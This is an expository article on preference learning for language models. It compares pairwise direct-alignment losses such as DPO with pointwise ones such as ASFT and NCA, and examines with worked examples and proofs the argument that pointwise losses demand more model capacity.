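# Model capacity and the choice between pairwise and pointwise losses in preference learning

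## Preference pairs and the two kinds of loss

Preference learning trains a model on judgements of the form "this output is better than that one". Developers use it to turn language models into chat assistants, and search engines used it earlier to order their results. The training loss, the number that training minimizes, can handle such a judgement in two ways. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the scores the model gives the better and the worse output. A pointwise loss has a separate term for each output, so it falls when the better output scores high and the worse one low relative to a fixed level. That level is the same for every prompt.

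Which loss works better may depend on a model's capacity, the range of functions it can represent, which grows with its size. A pairwise loss requires the model only to score the preferred answer in each pair above the other. A pointwise loss requires more, because every preferred answer must score above a common threshold and every dispreferred answer below it. According to the capacity argument, a small model can therefore underfit with a pointwise loss, failing even on its training data, where a pairwise loss would have taught it the right order. The evidence from real language models is mixed, and it is unclear whether the difference persists as models grow.

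The two names come from learning to rank, the branch of information retrieval that trains search engines to order documents. A pointwise method predicts the relevance of each document separately, while a pairwise method learns which of two documents should rank higher. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, sorted the losses now in use for language models into these two kinds. The losses differ in several ways at once, so a paper that reports a better loss often leaves unclear which difference helped. Gorbatovski and colleagues think it is mostly whether the loss is pairwise or pointwise. Lambert, in the textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, considers the choice of algorithm far less important than the choice of starting model and data.

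### From a preference pair to a score

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses to it, the chosen response $y_w$ (for "winner"), which a judge preferred, and the rejected response $y_l$ (for "loser"). The judge may be a person or a machine. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure with people, in which a model writes two answers to each prompt and labellers say which they prefer. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, built some of their pairs automatically. A model wrote five responses to each prompt, a ranking model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring became the chosen and rejected responses. In both procedures the labels are relative, so one response is labelled chosen and the other rejected even when both are excellent or both are terrible.

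Before preference training, developers usually put the model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate good answers. The loss is $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the whole response $y$ given the prompt $x$, the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens (words or pieces of words). SFT does little to separate good answers from bad ones, because nothing in its loss penalizes the bad ones. When Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on chosen responses alone in *ORPO*, the probability of the rejected responses rose too.

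The older method of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate reward model to score responses and then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Direct alignment skips both steps and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. It still needs a score $r(x, y)$ for each response, which it computes from the language model's own probabilities.

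The more common score is a log-ratio, the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities, which equals the difference between their logarithms:

$$r = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT. A score of 0 means that training has not changed the probability of the response, and a score of 1 means that the probability has grown by a factor of $e$, about 2.7.

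The alternative, which Hong and colleagues use, is the log-odds of the response, and it needs no reference model:

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{1 - P_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

$P_\theta$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, because the probability of a whole response is extremely small. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a total probability of $2^{-100}$, but its $P_\theta$ is 0.5 and its log-odds are 0. The log-odds are 0 whenever $P_\theta$ is one half, whereas the log-ratio is 0 when the model gives the response the same probability as the reference model does. This difference matters for pointwise losses, which compare each response's score with a fixed level.

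Most direct alignment losses also contain a factor β that scales the score. It comes from RLHF, where training maximises reward minus β times a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. In a loss that depends on β times the score, halving β doubles the log-ratio gap that the model needs to reach the same loss. A smaller β therefore lets training move the model further from the reference model. The same β may not constrain the model equally in two different losses.

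### The pairwise losses

Most pairwise losses start from a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Writing $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the scores of the chosen and the rejected response, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a judge prefers the former as

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The negative logarithm of this probability is the usual loss for training reward models. **Direct preference optimization (DPO)** is the same loss with the scaled log-ratio as the score:

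$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta r_w - \beta r_l)$$

Rafailov and colleagues derived the log-ratio by solving the RLHF objective exactly and rearranging the solution, which gives the reward as $\beta$ times the log-ratio plus $\beta \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, so it is infeasible to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so the $\beta \log Z(x)$ term is the same for both responses and cancels in the difference between their rewards. They state more generally that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt produce the same preference probabilities. A model's prompt offset, the average score it gives to the responses to one prompt, therefore has no effect on the DPO loss.

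The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens. If one response wins every comparison in the data, the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly only with an infinite gap, and Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that DPO then drives the probability of the losing response to zero whatever the value of β. Their remedy, **identity preference optimization (IPO)**, gives the gap a finite target:

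$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(r_w - r_l - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With β at 0.1, the target is a log-ratio gap of 5, and the loss penalizes overshooting it as much as falling short. (Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write τ where most later papers write β.) *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that every pair gets the same target, whether the judgement was close or easy.

**SimPO** drops the reference model. Its score is the average log-probability per token, and it requires the chosen response to lead by a margin γ:

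$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Dividing by the length $|y|$ corrects for the fact that longer responses tend to have lower total log-probabilities. Meng and colleagues found that without this correction, training favours longer but poorer text.

**Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO)** applies the logistic loss to the log-odds and adds an SFT term, with λ as a weight between the two:

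$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log P_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

ORPO as published is not purely pairwise, because its SFT term depends only on the chosen response. Gorbatovski and colleagues remove that term, run SFT as a separate stage beforehand, and scale the score by β. The resulting loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta r_w - \beta r_l)$, which is DPO with a different score.

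### The pointwise losses

The plainest pointwise loss is that of **aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT)**. It too uses the log-odds and came with an SFT term, which Gorbatovski and colleagues also move to a separate stage:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} = -\log \sigma(\beta r_w) - \log \sigma(-\beta r_l)$$

When β is 1, applying σ to the log-odds gives back $P_\theta$, and the loss becomes $-\log P_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log(1 - P_\theta(y_l \mid x))$. This is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no classification, with the chosen response labelled "yes" and the rejected one "no". Each term contains only one of the two responses.

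**Noise contrastive alignment (NCA)** also classifies single responses, but with a different question behind it. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, imagine drawing a response either from the ideal aligned model or from the pretrained one, and train the score to tell which of the two it came from. For a preference pair this gives

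$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\log \sigma(\beta r_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-\beta r_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-\beta r_l)$$

with the log-ratio as the score. The chosen response appears twice, once with an upward push and once with a weaker downward one, and the two balance where $\beta r_w = \log 2$, about 0.69. The rejected response gets only a downward push. Chen and colleagues wanted to stop a known side effect of DPO, in which the probability of the chosen response falls during training while that of the rejected response falls faster. They also work out what score each approach would reach in the ideal case. For InfoNCA, their generalisation of DPO, it is the true reward, suitably rescaled, plus an arbitrary function of the prompt. For NCA the function of the prompt is no longer arbitrary: the score has one correct level for each prompt. Both results assume unlimited model capacity.

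**APO-Zero**, a form of anchored preference optimization, leaves out the logarithms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-Zero}} = -\sigma(\beta r_w) + \sigma(\beta r_l)$$

Because σ stays between 0 and 1, this loss flattens when scores are very high or very low. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) reports experiments in which APO-Zero left both responses with higher scores than DPO did, as APO-Zero's designers intended.

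**Calibrated DPO (Cal-DPO)** fits the pointwise group only with a caveat. Gorbatovski and colleagues list it there, but its loss begins with a pairwise term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cal-DPO}} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l) + \left(r_w - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \left(r_l + \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The squared terms pull the chosen response towards $1/(2\beta)$ and the rejected one towards $-1/(2\beta)$. A little algebra turns their sum into

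$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(r_w - r_l - \frac{1}{\beta}\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(r_w + r_l)^2$$

The left part is a pairwise term that sets an IPO-style target for the gap, and the right part is a non-pairwise penalty on the prompt offset. Cal-DPO is therefore best read as a pairwise loss with an added penalty on scores that do not centre on zero. It belongs with the pointwise losses because this penalty makes the loss depend on the absolute level of the scores.

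### One pair in numbers

Suppose a model gives the chosen response a score of 2 and the rejected response a score of 1. Adding 5 to both makes the scores 7 and 6, which keeps the order correct and the gap at 1. With β at 1, the DPO loss is $-\log \sigma(1) \approx 0.31$ both before and after the change.

Unlike the pairwise loss, binary cross-entropy changes when both scores shift by the same amount. At scores of 2 and 1, the chosen response contributes 0.13 and the rejected one 1.31, for a total of 1.44. At 7 and 6, the chosen response contributes almost nothing, but the rejected one contributes 6.00 because a score of 6 means near-certainty that it deserves a "yes". The total more than quadruples, although the ranking is the same. Lowering the scores to 0.5 and −0.5 instead reduces the loss to 0.95, the lowest possible with a gap of 1.

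The table shows all eight losses for the same pair, with β set to 1 and SimPO's margin γ set to 0.5. ORPO and ASFT are shown without their SFT terms.

| Loss | Kind | Scores 2 and 1 | Scores 7 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| IPO | pairwise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| ASFT (binary cross-entropy) | pointwise | 1.44 | 6.00 |
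| NCA | pointwise | 1.85 | 6.50 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | −0.15 | −0.002 |
| Cal-DPO | pairwise term plus two pointwise terms | 4.81 | 84.81 |

The losses have different scales, so values can be compared only within a row. APO-Zero also gets worse, but its change is small in absolute terms because its value always lies between −1 and 1.

The arithmetic simplifies by treating a score as a number that can take any value. SimPO's score, an average log-probability, cannot rise above zero. With the log-ratio score and β at 1, adding 5 to both scores means multiplying each response's probability by about 148. Because the probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt must sum to 1, a language model can do this only by taking probability away from other responses.

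### Three meanings of "pairwise"

The word "pairwise" can describe the data, the loss or the way a model processes its input, and researchers do not always specify which they mean.

Pairwise data consist of preference pairs rather than single responses marked good or bad. All eight losses above, including the pointwise ones, are trained on pairs. Other methods, such as Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), learn from unpaired responses. Chen and colleagues call the version of their loss for preference data "pairwise NCA", although its form is pointwise. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use "pointwise reward" for any score that belongs to a single response, and in that sense DPO relies on pointwise rewards even though its loss is pairwise.

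Joint comparison is a property of the model. A joint comparison model reads both responses at once and picks the better one without first scoring each separately. Two of the benchmarks that Meng and colleagues use, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, work this way, with GPT-4 Turbo comparing a model's answer to a baseline answer. In a third, MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades one answer at a time from 1 to 10. Joint comparison can express preferences that no set of separate scores can reproduce. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example in which one response beats a second 99% of the time, the second beats a third 75% of the time, and the third beats the first 75% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each response in this cycle would need a higher score than the next, which is impossible.

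A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between two scores, and the model computes each score without the other response as input. The capacity argument compares losses using the same pairs and the same model, so only the way the two scores enter the loss changes.

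## Why a pointwise loss needs more capacity

A model may score every response to one prompt above every response to another, whatever their quality. For example, if scores are log-odds, two answers to a factual question will usually start with higher scores than two poems, because the wording of a stock factual answer is more predictable. Such differences between prompts do not affect a pairwise loss, but a pointwise loss falls when the model removes them. In the ICML 2026 version of their paper, Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that removing them uses up capacity, and that a model with no spare capacity ranks responses worse as a result.

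The claim about what the two losses reward is mathematical and holds very generally. It is much harder to establish that the extra work makes a model's ranking worse, which is a hypothesis about particular models and data.

### Two ways of failing to separate responses

A small model that "cannot separate" chosen from rejected responses may be giving some rejected responses higher scores than the chosen ones they are paired with, or it may rank every pair correctly but have no single threshold with all the chosen responses above it and all the rejected ones below. Suppose a model gives the chosen and rejected responses to one prompt scores of 5 and 4, and those to another prompt scores of −1 and −2. Both pairs are in the right order, but no threshold separates chosen from rejected, because the chosen response to the second prompt scores lower than the rejected response to the first.

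A pointwise loss needs more capacity because the model must represent a common threshold as well as the right order. If a model can represent the order but not the threshold, no errors remain under a pairwise loss once it has learned the order, while a pointwise loss stays high and keeps changing the model. A pairwise loss does not help if the model cannot represent the order.

With one pair per prompt, the prompt offset $b$ is the midpoint of the two scores. If the gap between them is $d$, the scores are $b + d/2$ and $b - d/2$, and a threshold at zero separates them only if $d/2 > |b|$. In the example, $d/2$ is 0.5 for both prompts, while $b$ is 4.5 for one and −1.5 for the other. Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not help, because it scales the gaps and offsets equally. The model has to widen the gaps relative to the offsets, or learn each prompt's offset and subtract it.

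### The prompt offset and the total score gradient

Gorbatovski and colleagues define the offset for any number of responses. Let $q_x(y)$ be the share of response $y$ among all the responses to prompt $x$ in the dataset. The prompt offset is the average score under these shares:

$$b(x) = \sum_y q_x(y)\, r(x,y)$$

They first check that training can change the offset at all. For simplicity, they give each whole response its own logit, the raw number that a model turns into a probability. With the log-ratio as the score, their formula for the effect of a response's logit on the offset reduces to $q_x(y) - \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. This is zero for every response only if the model's probabilities equal the shares in the dataset. Otherwise, the offset can change, and whether it does depends on the loss.

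The total score gradient measures this push. It is the sum of the derivatives of the loss $L$ with respect to all the scores for one prompt:

$$G(x) = \sum_y \frac{\partial L}{\partial r(x,y)}$$

Adding a small number $\varepsilon$ to every score for the prompt raises the offset by $\varepsilon$ and changes the loss by $\varepsilon\, G(x)$. If $G(x)$ is positive, lowering all the scores together reduces the loss. If it is zero, a small common shift leaves the loss unchanged.

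$G(x)$ is always zero for a pairwise loss. Such a loss has the form $\phi(r_w - r_l)$ for some function $\phi$, so its derivative is $\phi'(r_w - r_l)$ with respect to the chosen score and $-\phi'(r_w - r_l)$ with respect to the rejected score. The two cancel within every pair, so they also cancel in the sum over all pairs for a prompt, even when one response appears in several of them. This result applies to DPO, IPO, SimPO, and ORPO without its SFT term.

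A pointwise loss has the form $\psi_+(r_w) + \psi_-(r_l)$, and nothing in this form makes the two derivatives cancel. For binary cross-entropy with β at 1, they are $\sigma(r_w) - 1$ and $\sigma(r_l)$, so one pair contributes

$$G(x) = \sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l) - 1$$

$G = \sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l) - 1$ is zero only when $r_l = -r_w$, so the two scores must be equally far from zero on opposite sides. At scores of 0.5 and −0.5, $G$ is zero. At 2 and 1 it is 0.61, and at 7 and 6 it is almost 1, although the model ranks the pair correctly in both cases. When a prompt has several pairs, only the sum of their $G$ values has to be zero for the loss to be in balance, so the individual pairs can be off-centre.

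The other pointwise losses also push on the offset, but by different amounts. Cal-DPO's pairwise term adds nothing to $G$, but its two squared terms contribute $2(r_w + r_l)$, which grows without limit as the scores move away from zero. APO-Zero's push shrinks toward zero. At scores of 7 and 6 it is only 0.0016, because the loss is nearly flat there. If this push is what hurts pointwise losses, APO-Zero should suffer less than Cal-DPO from prompts whose scores are centred far from zero.

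### What the missing capacity would buy

Suppose now that the model has capacity to spare and can add any number $c(x)$ to both scores for a prompt. With one pair per prompt, binary cross-entropy becomes

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(r_w + c)}\right) + \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_l + c}\right)$$

Its derivative with respect to $c$ is zero when $r_l + c = -(r_w + c)$, so the best choice is $c = -(r_w + r_l)/2$, which cancels the prompt offset exactly. Substituting it gives

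$$\min_{c}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}} = 2\log\left(1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)/2}\right)$$

Minimizing a pointwise loss over the offset shared by a prompt's scores leaves a loss that depends only on the difference between the scores, which is a pairwise loss. A model that can set each prompt's offset freely therefore gets pairwise training from a pointwise loss. If the model can't do this, it has to reduce the loss in other ways, which may disturb the ranking.

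This pairwise loss equals $-2\log\sigma\big((r_w - r_l)/2\big)$, which is twice the DPO loss with β halved. Both losses have the same gradient with respect to the score gap when the scores are equal, but DPO's gradient shrinks faster as the gap widens. At a gap of 3, its magnitude is 0.05, compared with 0.18 for this loss. So even with unlimited capacity the two losses behave differently at the same β, and a fair comparison requires tuning β separately for each, as Gorbatovski and colleagues did.

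The equivalence is exact only with one pair per prompt. With several pairs, the same $c(x)$ applies to all of them and cannot centre each one. If a response wins one comparison and loses another, binary cross-entropy labels the same text both "yes" and "no". A pairwise loss avoids this conflict because the response can score between the other two responses.

The offset takes more capacity to learn when it is harder to predict from the prompt. If all poems score low and all factual answers score high, a simple rule based on the type of prompt will account for most of the offset. If the offsets follow no simple pattern, the model must in effect memorize a number for every training prompt, and those numbers will not help with new prompts.

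### Pointwise loss as an upper bound

An inequality connects the two losses without any assumption about capacity. For any two numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$-\log\sigma(a - b) \;\le\; -\log\sigma(a) - \log\sigma(-b)$$

For any real numbers $a$ and $b$ (here $b$ is not the offset), $\log(1 + e^{b-a}) < \log(1 + e^{-a}) + \log(1 + e^{b})$. This is because the right side is the logarithm of $(1 + e^{-a})(1 + e^{b})$, which equals $1 + e^{b-a}$ plus the positive terms $e^{-a}$ and $e^{b}$. If $a$ and $b$ are the log-odds of the chosen and rejected responses, the left side is the ORPO loss and the right side is the ASFT loss, both without their SFT terms. ASFT therefore bounds ORPO from above. Gorbatovski and colleagues also prove this bound, but they assume that the two probabilities sum to at most 1. The proof here doesn't need that assumption, which geometric means of token probabilities can violate.

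The difference between the two sides has a meaning of its own. Suppose the model classifies each response separately as good or bad. Binary cross-entropy is the negative log-probability that it calls the chosen response good and the rejected one bad. The pairwise loss is the negative log of the same probability given that exactly one of the two is good. The difference is

$$-\log\Big(\sigma(a)\,\sigma(-b) + \sigma(-a)\,\sigma(b)\Big)$$

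which is the penalty for not predicting that exactly one of them is good. At scores of 2 and 1, the pointwise total of 1.44 consists of 0.31 for the ranking and 1.13 for this prediction. At 7 and 6, the ranking part is still 0.31 and the other part has grown to 5.69. Under a pairwise loss the model never has to make this prediction, because the form of the loss already takes for granted that one response won.

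A low pointwise loss guarantees a good ranking, because a pair in the wrong order has a binary cross-entropy of at least $2\log 2$, about 1.39. But a high pointwise loss doesn't imply a bad ranking. A pair with scores of 7 and 6 has a high loss even though it is in the right order. In the first version of their paper, from February 2025, Gorbatovski and colleagues remarked that minimizing ASFT also minimizes ORPO. That is a safe assumption when the model can bring the ASFT loss close to zero. When the model underfits, the parameters that minimize ASFT need not minimize ORPO, because ASFT is only an upper bound on ORPO.

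### Three prompts and two weights

An invented example with three preference pairs shows how this can go wrong. Each response has two numerical features, A and B. The model's score is a weighted sum of them, so its capacity is just two weights.

| Prompt | Chosen (A, B) | Rejected (A, B) | Midpoint | Chosen minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1.5, 0.5) | (−2.5, −0.5) | (−2, 0) | (1, 1) |
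| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 3 | (2.5, −0.75) | (1.5, 0.75) | (2, 0) | (1, −1.5) |

In every pair the chosen response has one more unit of A, so any positive weight on A and zero weight on B ranks all three pairs correctly. But A also varies a lot from prompt to prompt, which makes the problem difficult for a pointwise loss.

Take the simplest pointwise method, least squares with a target of +1 for each chosen response and −1 for each rejected one. For weights $w$, midpoint $m$ and difference $\delta$, the squared errors of one pair add up to

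$$2\,(w \cdot m)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(w \cdot \delta - 2)^2$$

The left part penalizes the prompt offset, and the right part is a pairwise loss with a target gap of 2. Minimizing the total over the three prompts gives weights of about (0.17, 0.22). The gaps are then 0.38, 0.38 and −0.15, so the model ranks the third pair in the wrong order. Adding a common intercept does not help, because the midpoints average to zero.

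Regression on the differences alone gives weights of (2, 0) and a gap of exactly 2 in every pair. These weights rank every pair correctly, but their total squared error under the pointwise loss is 64, compared with 5.4 for the weights that misrank a pair and 6 for a model that scores everything zero. Minimizing the pointwise loss requires taking nearly all the weight off feature A, because A produces the offsets. Feature B then decides the order, and it points the wrong way on the third prompt. Binary cross-entropy leads to weights of about (0.36, 0.47) and misranks the same pair, so the error isn't specific to squared loss.

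Giving each prompt its own intercept fixes the pointwise fit. The weights return to (2, 0), the intercepts are 4, 0 and −4, and the model matches every target exactly. In this example, one extra weight on a prompt feature with values −2, 0 and 2 would give the same fit. The next table shows how many pairs each least-squares fit ranks correctly with different model inputs.

| Inputs | Pointwise | Pairwise |
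|---|---|---|
| B | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| A | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| A and B | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| A, B and the prompt feature | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The gap between pairwise and pointwise rankings appears only at intermediate capacity. Adding B to a model that had only A even makes the pointwise ranking worse, because the model can then lower the loss without creating offsets. Adding the prompt feature as well removes this trade-off.

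The failure depends on A both ranking the responses and distinguishing the prompts. If the prompts differed along a third feature unrelated to preference, the pointwise fit would give that feature zero weight and rank all three pairs correctly. Limited capacity therefore produces a gap only when the directions that carry the ranking also carry the offsets. The gradient argument does not establish how often that happens in a language model.

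### Two accounts of the role of model size

Gorbatovski and colleagues offered a different explanation in a paper posted in February 2025. They had found little difference between the two kinds of loss in a smaller language model and a clear difference in a larger one. They suggested that in small models "limited capacity may hinder the ability to fully exploit pairwise gradient signals". On this account, a model has to be large enough to benefit from a pairwise loss, so the gap should grow with size. They did not explain why pairwise gradients would be harder to use than pointwise ones in a small model. They also warned that the advantage might shift in models beyond the sizes they had tried.

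In the abstract of their May 2025 revision, Gorbatovski and colleagues changed their explanation, tracing the gap to how the losses interact with prompt-specific biases. The ICML version develops this into the argument above and makes a different prediction. The gap should be small for a model that is very weak for its task and largest for one of intermediate strength, which can cancel some of the offset but only at the expense of ranking. It should disappear for a model with ample capacity, which can cancel the offset and still rank well. In their lay summary for the conference, they describe the advantage as greatest on tasks of medium difficulty.

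| Capacity relative to the task | Account of February 2025 | ICML account |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | little gap | little gap |
| Intermediate | clear gap | largest gap |
| Ample | gap remains or grows | no gap |

The two accounts differ only in the last row. Both are consistent with a gap that grows from a small model to a medium-sized one. Distinguishing them requires a model large enough that the task is easy for it, or an easier task for the same model. The small-network experiment in the ICML version includes networks for which the task is easy.

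If the February account is right, pairwise losses matter more as models grow, whereas the ICML account implies that they matter less on any fixed task. But developers tend to give larger models harder tasks, so the gap between pairwise and pointwise losses could persist indefinitely even under the ICML account.

The ICML account is also harder to refute, since a missing gap can mean that the task was too easy or too hard. To test it properly, a researcher would need to say beforehand where the model and task lie on this scale, using a measure of difficulty other than the gap itself. The prediction for very weak models also doesn't follow from the gradients. The two-weight model above is about as small as a model can be, yet it shows a gap because a pairwise loss happens to suit it perfectly. The gap would vanish in weak models only if the pairwise loss failed there too, which is plausible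 on hard tasks but is a separate assumption.

### Weak points of the argument

The total score gradient measures an incentive. It does not measure capacity, and no step of the proof counts parameters or bounds the functions that a model can represent. Gorbatovski and colleagues are explicit that the common shift in scores is hypothetical, and that whether a model can carry it out depends on how it is built. Actual training changes parameters, and one parameter affects the scores of many responses to many prompts at once. A pairwise loss can therefore move the offset as a side effect, although it provides no incentive to do so. They add that a sufficiently expressive model could even remove the offsets this way. To get from the incentive to a worse ranking, one needs the further premise that the two tasks compete for the same capacity, and only experiments can supply it. (Finite-sample theorems,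 which ask how many examples each method needs, approach the matter from another side.)

Log-ratios and log-odds also start training from different values. Log-ratios are all zero at first, so binary cross-entropy on them starts with no prompt offsets ($G(x) = 0$). Any offsets arise later, as by-products of learning the preferences. Log-odds can differ between prompts from the first step. If the main difficulty were removing existing offsets, ASFT, which uses log-odds, should be affected more than NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero, which use log-ratios.

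A small β weakens the incentive. Gorbatovski and colleagues proved in the February version that, as β approaches zero, the gradients of pointwise and pairwise losses with the same kind of score point in the same direction. This happens because $\sigma(\beta r)$ is then close to one half for every response, so the upward push on the chosen response and the downward push on the rejected one nearly balance. The best values of β in their experiments were often tiny. For NCA on Llama 3.1 8B, the best β was 0.0003. Suppose both log-ratios for a prompt have risen to 100. At that β, NCA pushes the chosen response up with a strength of 0.239 and the rejected one down with a strength of 0.254. The net push on the offset is 0.015, about 6% of either. A weak push in a constant direction may still add up over thousands of steps, but the calculation makes it less obvious that offsets explain a large gap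 at such settings.

Then there is the constraint that probabilities sum to one. For log-ratio scores it takes the form

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)} = 1$$

where the sum runs over every possible response. The scores of all responses cannot rise together, so a language model cannot make a truly uniform shift. In an extreme case with only two possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, the constraint becomes $e^{r_w} + e^{r_l} = 2$. Scores at equal distances from zero then satisfy it only if both are zero. No amount of capacity would let such a model centre its scores and also prefer one response. Real prompts have so many possible responses that the two in the dataset hold a minute share of the probability, and the others can absorb the change.

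The offset matters in a language model because shifting it moves probability to or from those other responses, whereas it has no effect in a reward model that only ranks responses to the same prompt. Two language models can have the same gap on every training pair and still write different text, because one has kept its probability on responses like those in the data and the other has moved it elsewhere. NCA targets a side effect of DPO, the falling probability of the chosen response, which involves the level of the probabilities and not only their order. Capacity used to fit the offset might therefore be useful, although it counts as waste in the capacity argument, where the goal is ranking.

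Gorbatovski and colleagues limit their conclusions to offline training on a fixed set of binary preferences. They do not claim that the conclusions hold for online or iterative methods, in which the model produces new responses as it learns. The definition of the offset depends on this restriction because it averages over shares $q_x(y)$ that stay the same during training. If the model writes the responses, those shares change with its parameters, and the average can change even when no individual score does.

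## What has been proved about when pairwise losses help

With unlimited capacity and unlimited data, minimizing a suitable pointwise loss gives the best possible ranking, so a pairwise loss cannot improve on it. Proofs of this have existed since 2011, but they do not cover the models that the capacity argument is about, which can represent only some scoring functions. The closest result for such models comes from *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that can learn how responses to a prompt differ but cannot represent the prompt offset. It proves that, for these models, a pairwise loss avoids an error that can occur with a pointwise loss, although the pairwise loss sometimes needs more data.

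### Ranking with unlimited capacity

The early proofs concern bipartite ranking, where a scoring function should rank the good items in a single list above the bad ones. The ranking error is the probability that a random bad item scores higher than a random good one. Let $\eta$ be the probability that an item is good, given everything the model can observe about it. Sorting by $\eta$ minimizes the ranking error, so minimizing a pointwise loss also gives an optimal ranking if the score that minimizes the loss increases with $\eta$.

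For binary cross-entropy, the expected loss of giving an item the score $r$ is

$$-\eta \log\sigma(r) - (1-\eta)\log\sigma(-r)$$

and the minimum is at $r = \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, which does rise with $\eta$. The same calculation for NCA, with β at 1, gives $r = \log 2\eta$, which also rises. APO-Zero fails the test. Its expected loss is $(1-2\eta)\,\sigma(r)$, so the best score is infinitely high for every response with $\eta$ above one half and infinitely low for every response below. Two good responses of different quality then end up with the same score.

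Kotłowski, Dembczyński and Hüllermeier (2011), in *Bipartite Ranking through Minimization of Univariate Loss*, point out the same problem with plain classification error. If 1% of items are good, a classifier that labels every item bad is right 99% of the time but ranks no better than chance.

Real training stops short of the minimum, so it matters how much ranking error a small excess in the loss can cause. Regret is the amount by which a model's error or loss exceeds the lowest achievable value. Kotłowski and colleagues proved that ranking regret is at most twice the square root of the cross-entropy regret, provided the loss gives good and bad items equal total weight. Agarwal (2018), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*, removed the need for reweighting and extended the result to a broad family of losses. The family includes every loss that penalizes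 a wrong estimate of $\eta$ at least in proportion to the square of the mistake. For cross-entropy, Agarwal's bound is

$$\text{ranking regret} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\,p(1-p)}\sqrt{\text{cross-entropy regret}}$$

where $p$ is the share of good items. Preference pairs have one chosen response for each rejected one, so $p$ is one half and the factor is about 2.83. The cross-entropy regret has to fall below 1/32, or about 0.03 per response, before the bound guarantees a ranking regret below 0.5.

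Both papers measure regret against the best of all scoring functions, including those that the model cannot represent, so a restricted model may never get its regret close to zero, however long it trains. In the earlier example with three prompts and two weights, the labels are certain, so the lowest cross-entropy over all scoring functions is zero. The two-weight model can get no lower than about 0.64 per response. Agarwal's bound then limits the ranking regret to 2.26, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

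Another limitation is that these results concern a single list, while preference learning only needs the right order within each prompt. Dembczyński, Kotłowski and Hüllermeier (2012) came closer in *Consistent Multilabel Ranking through Univariate Loss Minimization*, which studies models that rank a set of labels separately for each item, for example the possible topics of an article. They proved that minimizing the pointwise logistic or exponential loss also minimizes ranking error in this setting. Wei Gao and Zhi-Hua Zhou had shown in 2011 that minimizing the usual pairwise losses does not always do so.

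The reason lies in a simple identity. If $Y_i$ is 1 when label $i$ applies and 0 otherwise, then for any item

$$P(Y_i = 1, Y_j = 0) - P(Y_i = 0, Y_j = 1) = P(Y_i = 1) - P(Y_j = 1)$$

The left side determines which label should rank higher, and the right side depends only on each label's individual probability, which a pointwise loss estimates. A pairwise loss fits differences between scores, and each label appears in several of them. When the labels depend on one another, there may be no set of scores that fits every difference, and the best-fitting scores can put two labels in the wrong order. This cannot happen with only two responses per prompt, because there is only one difference to fit.

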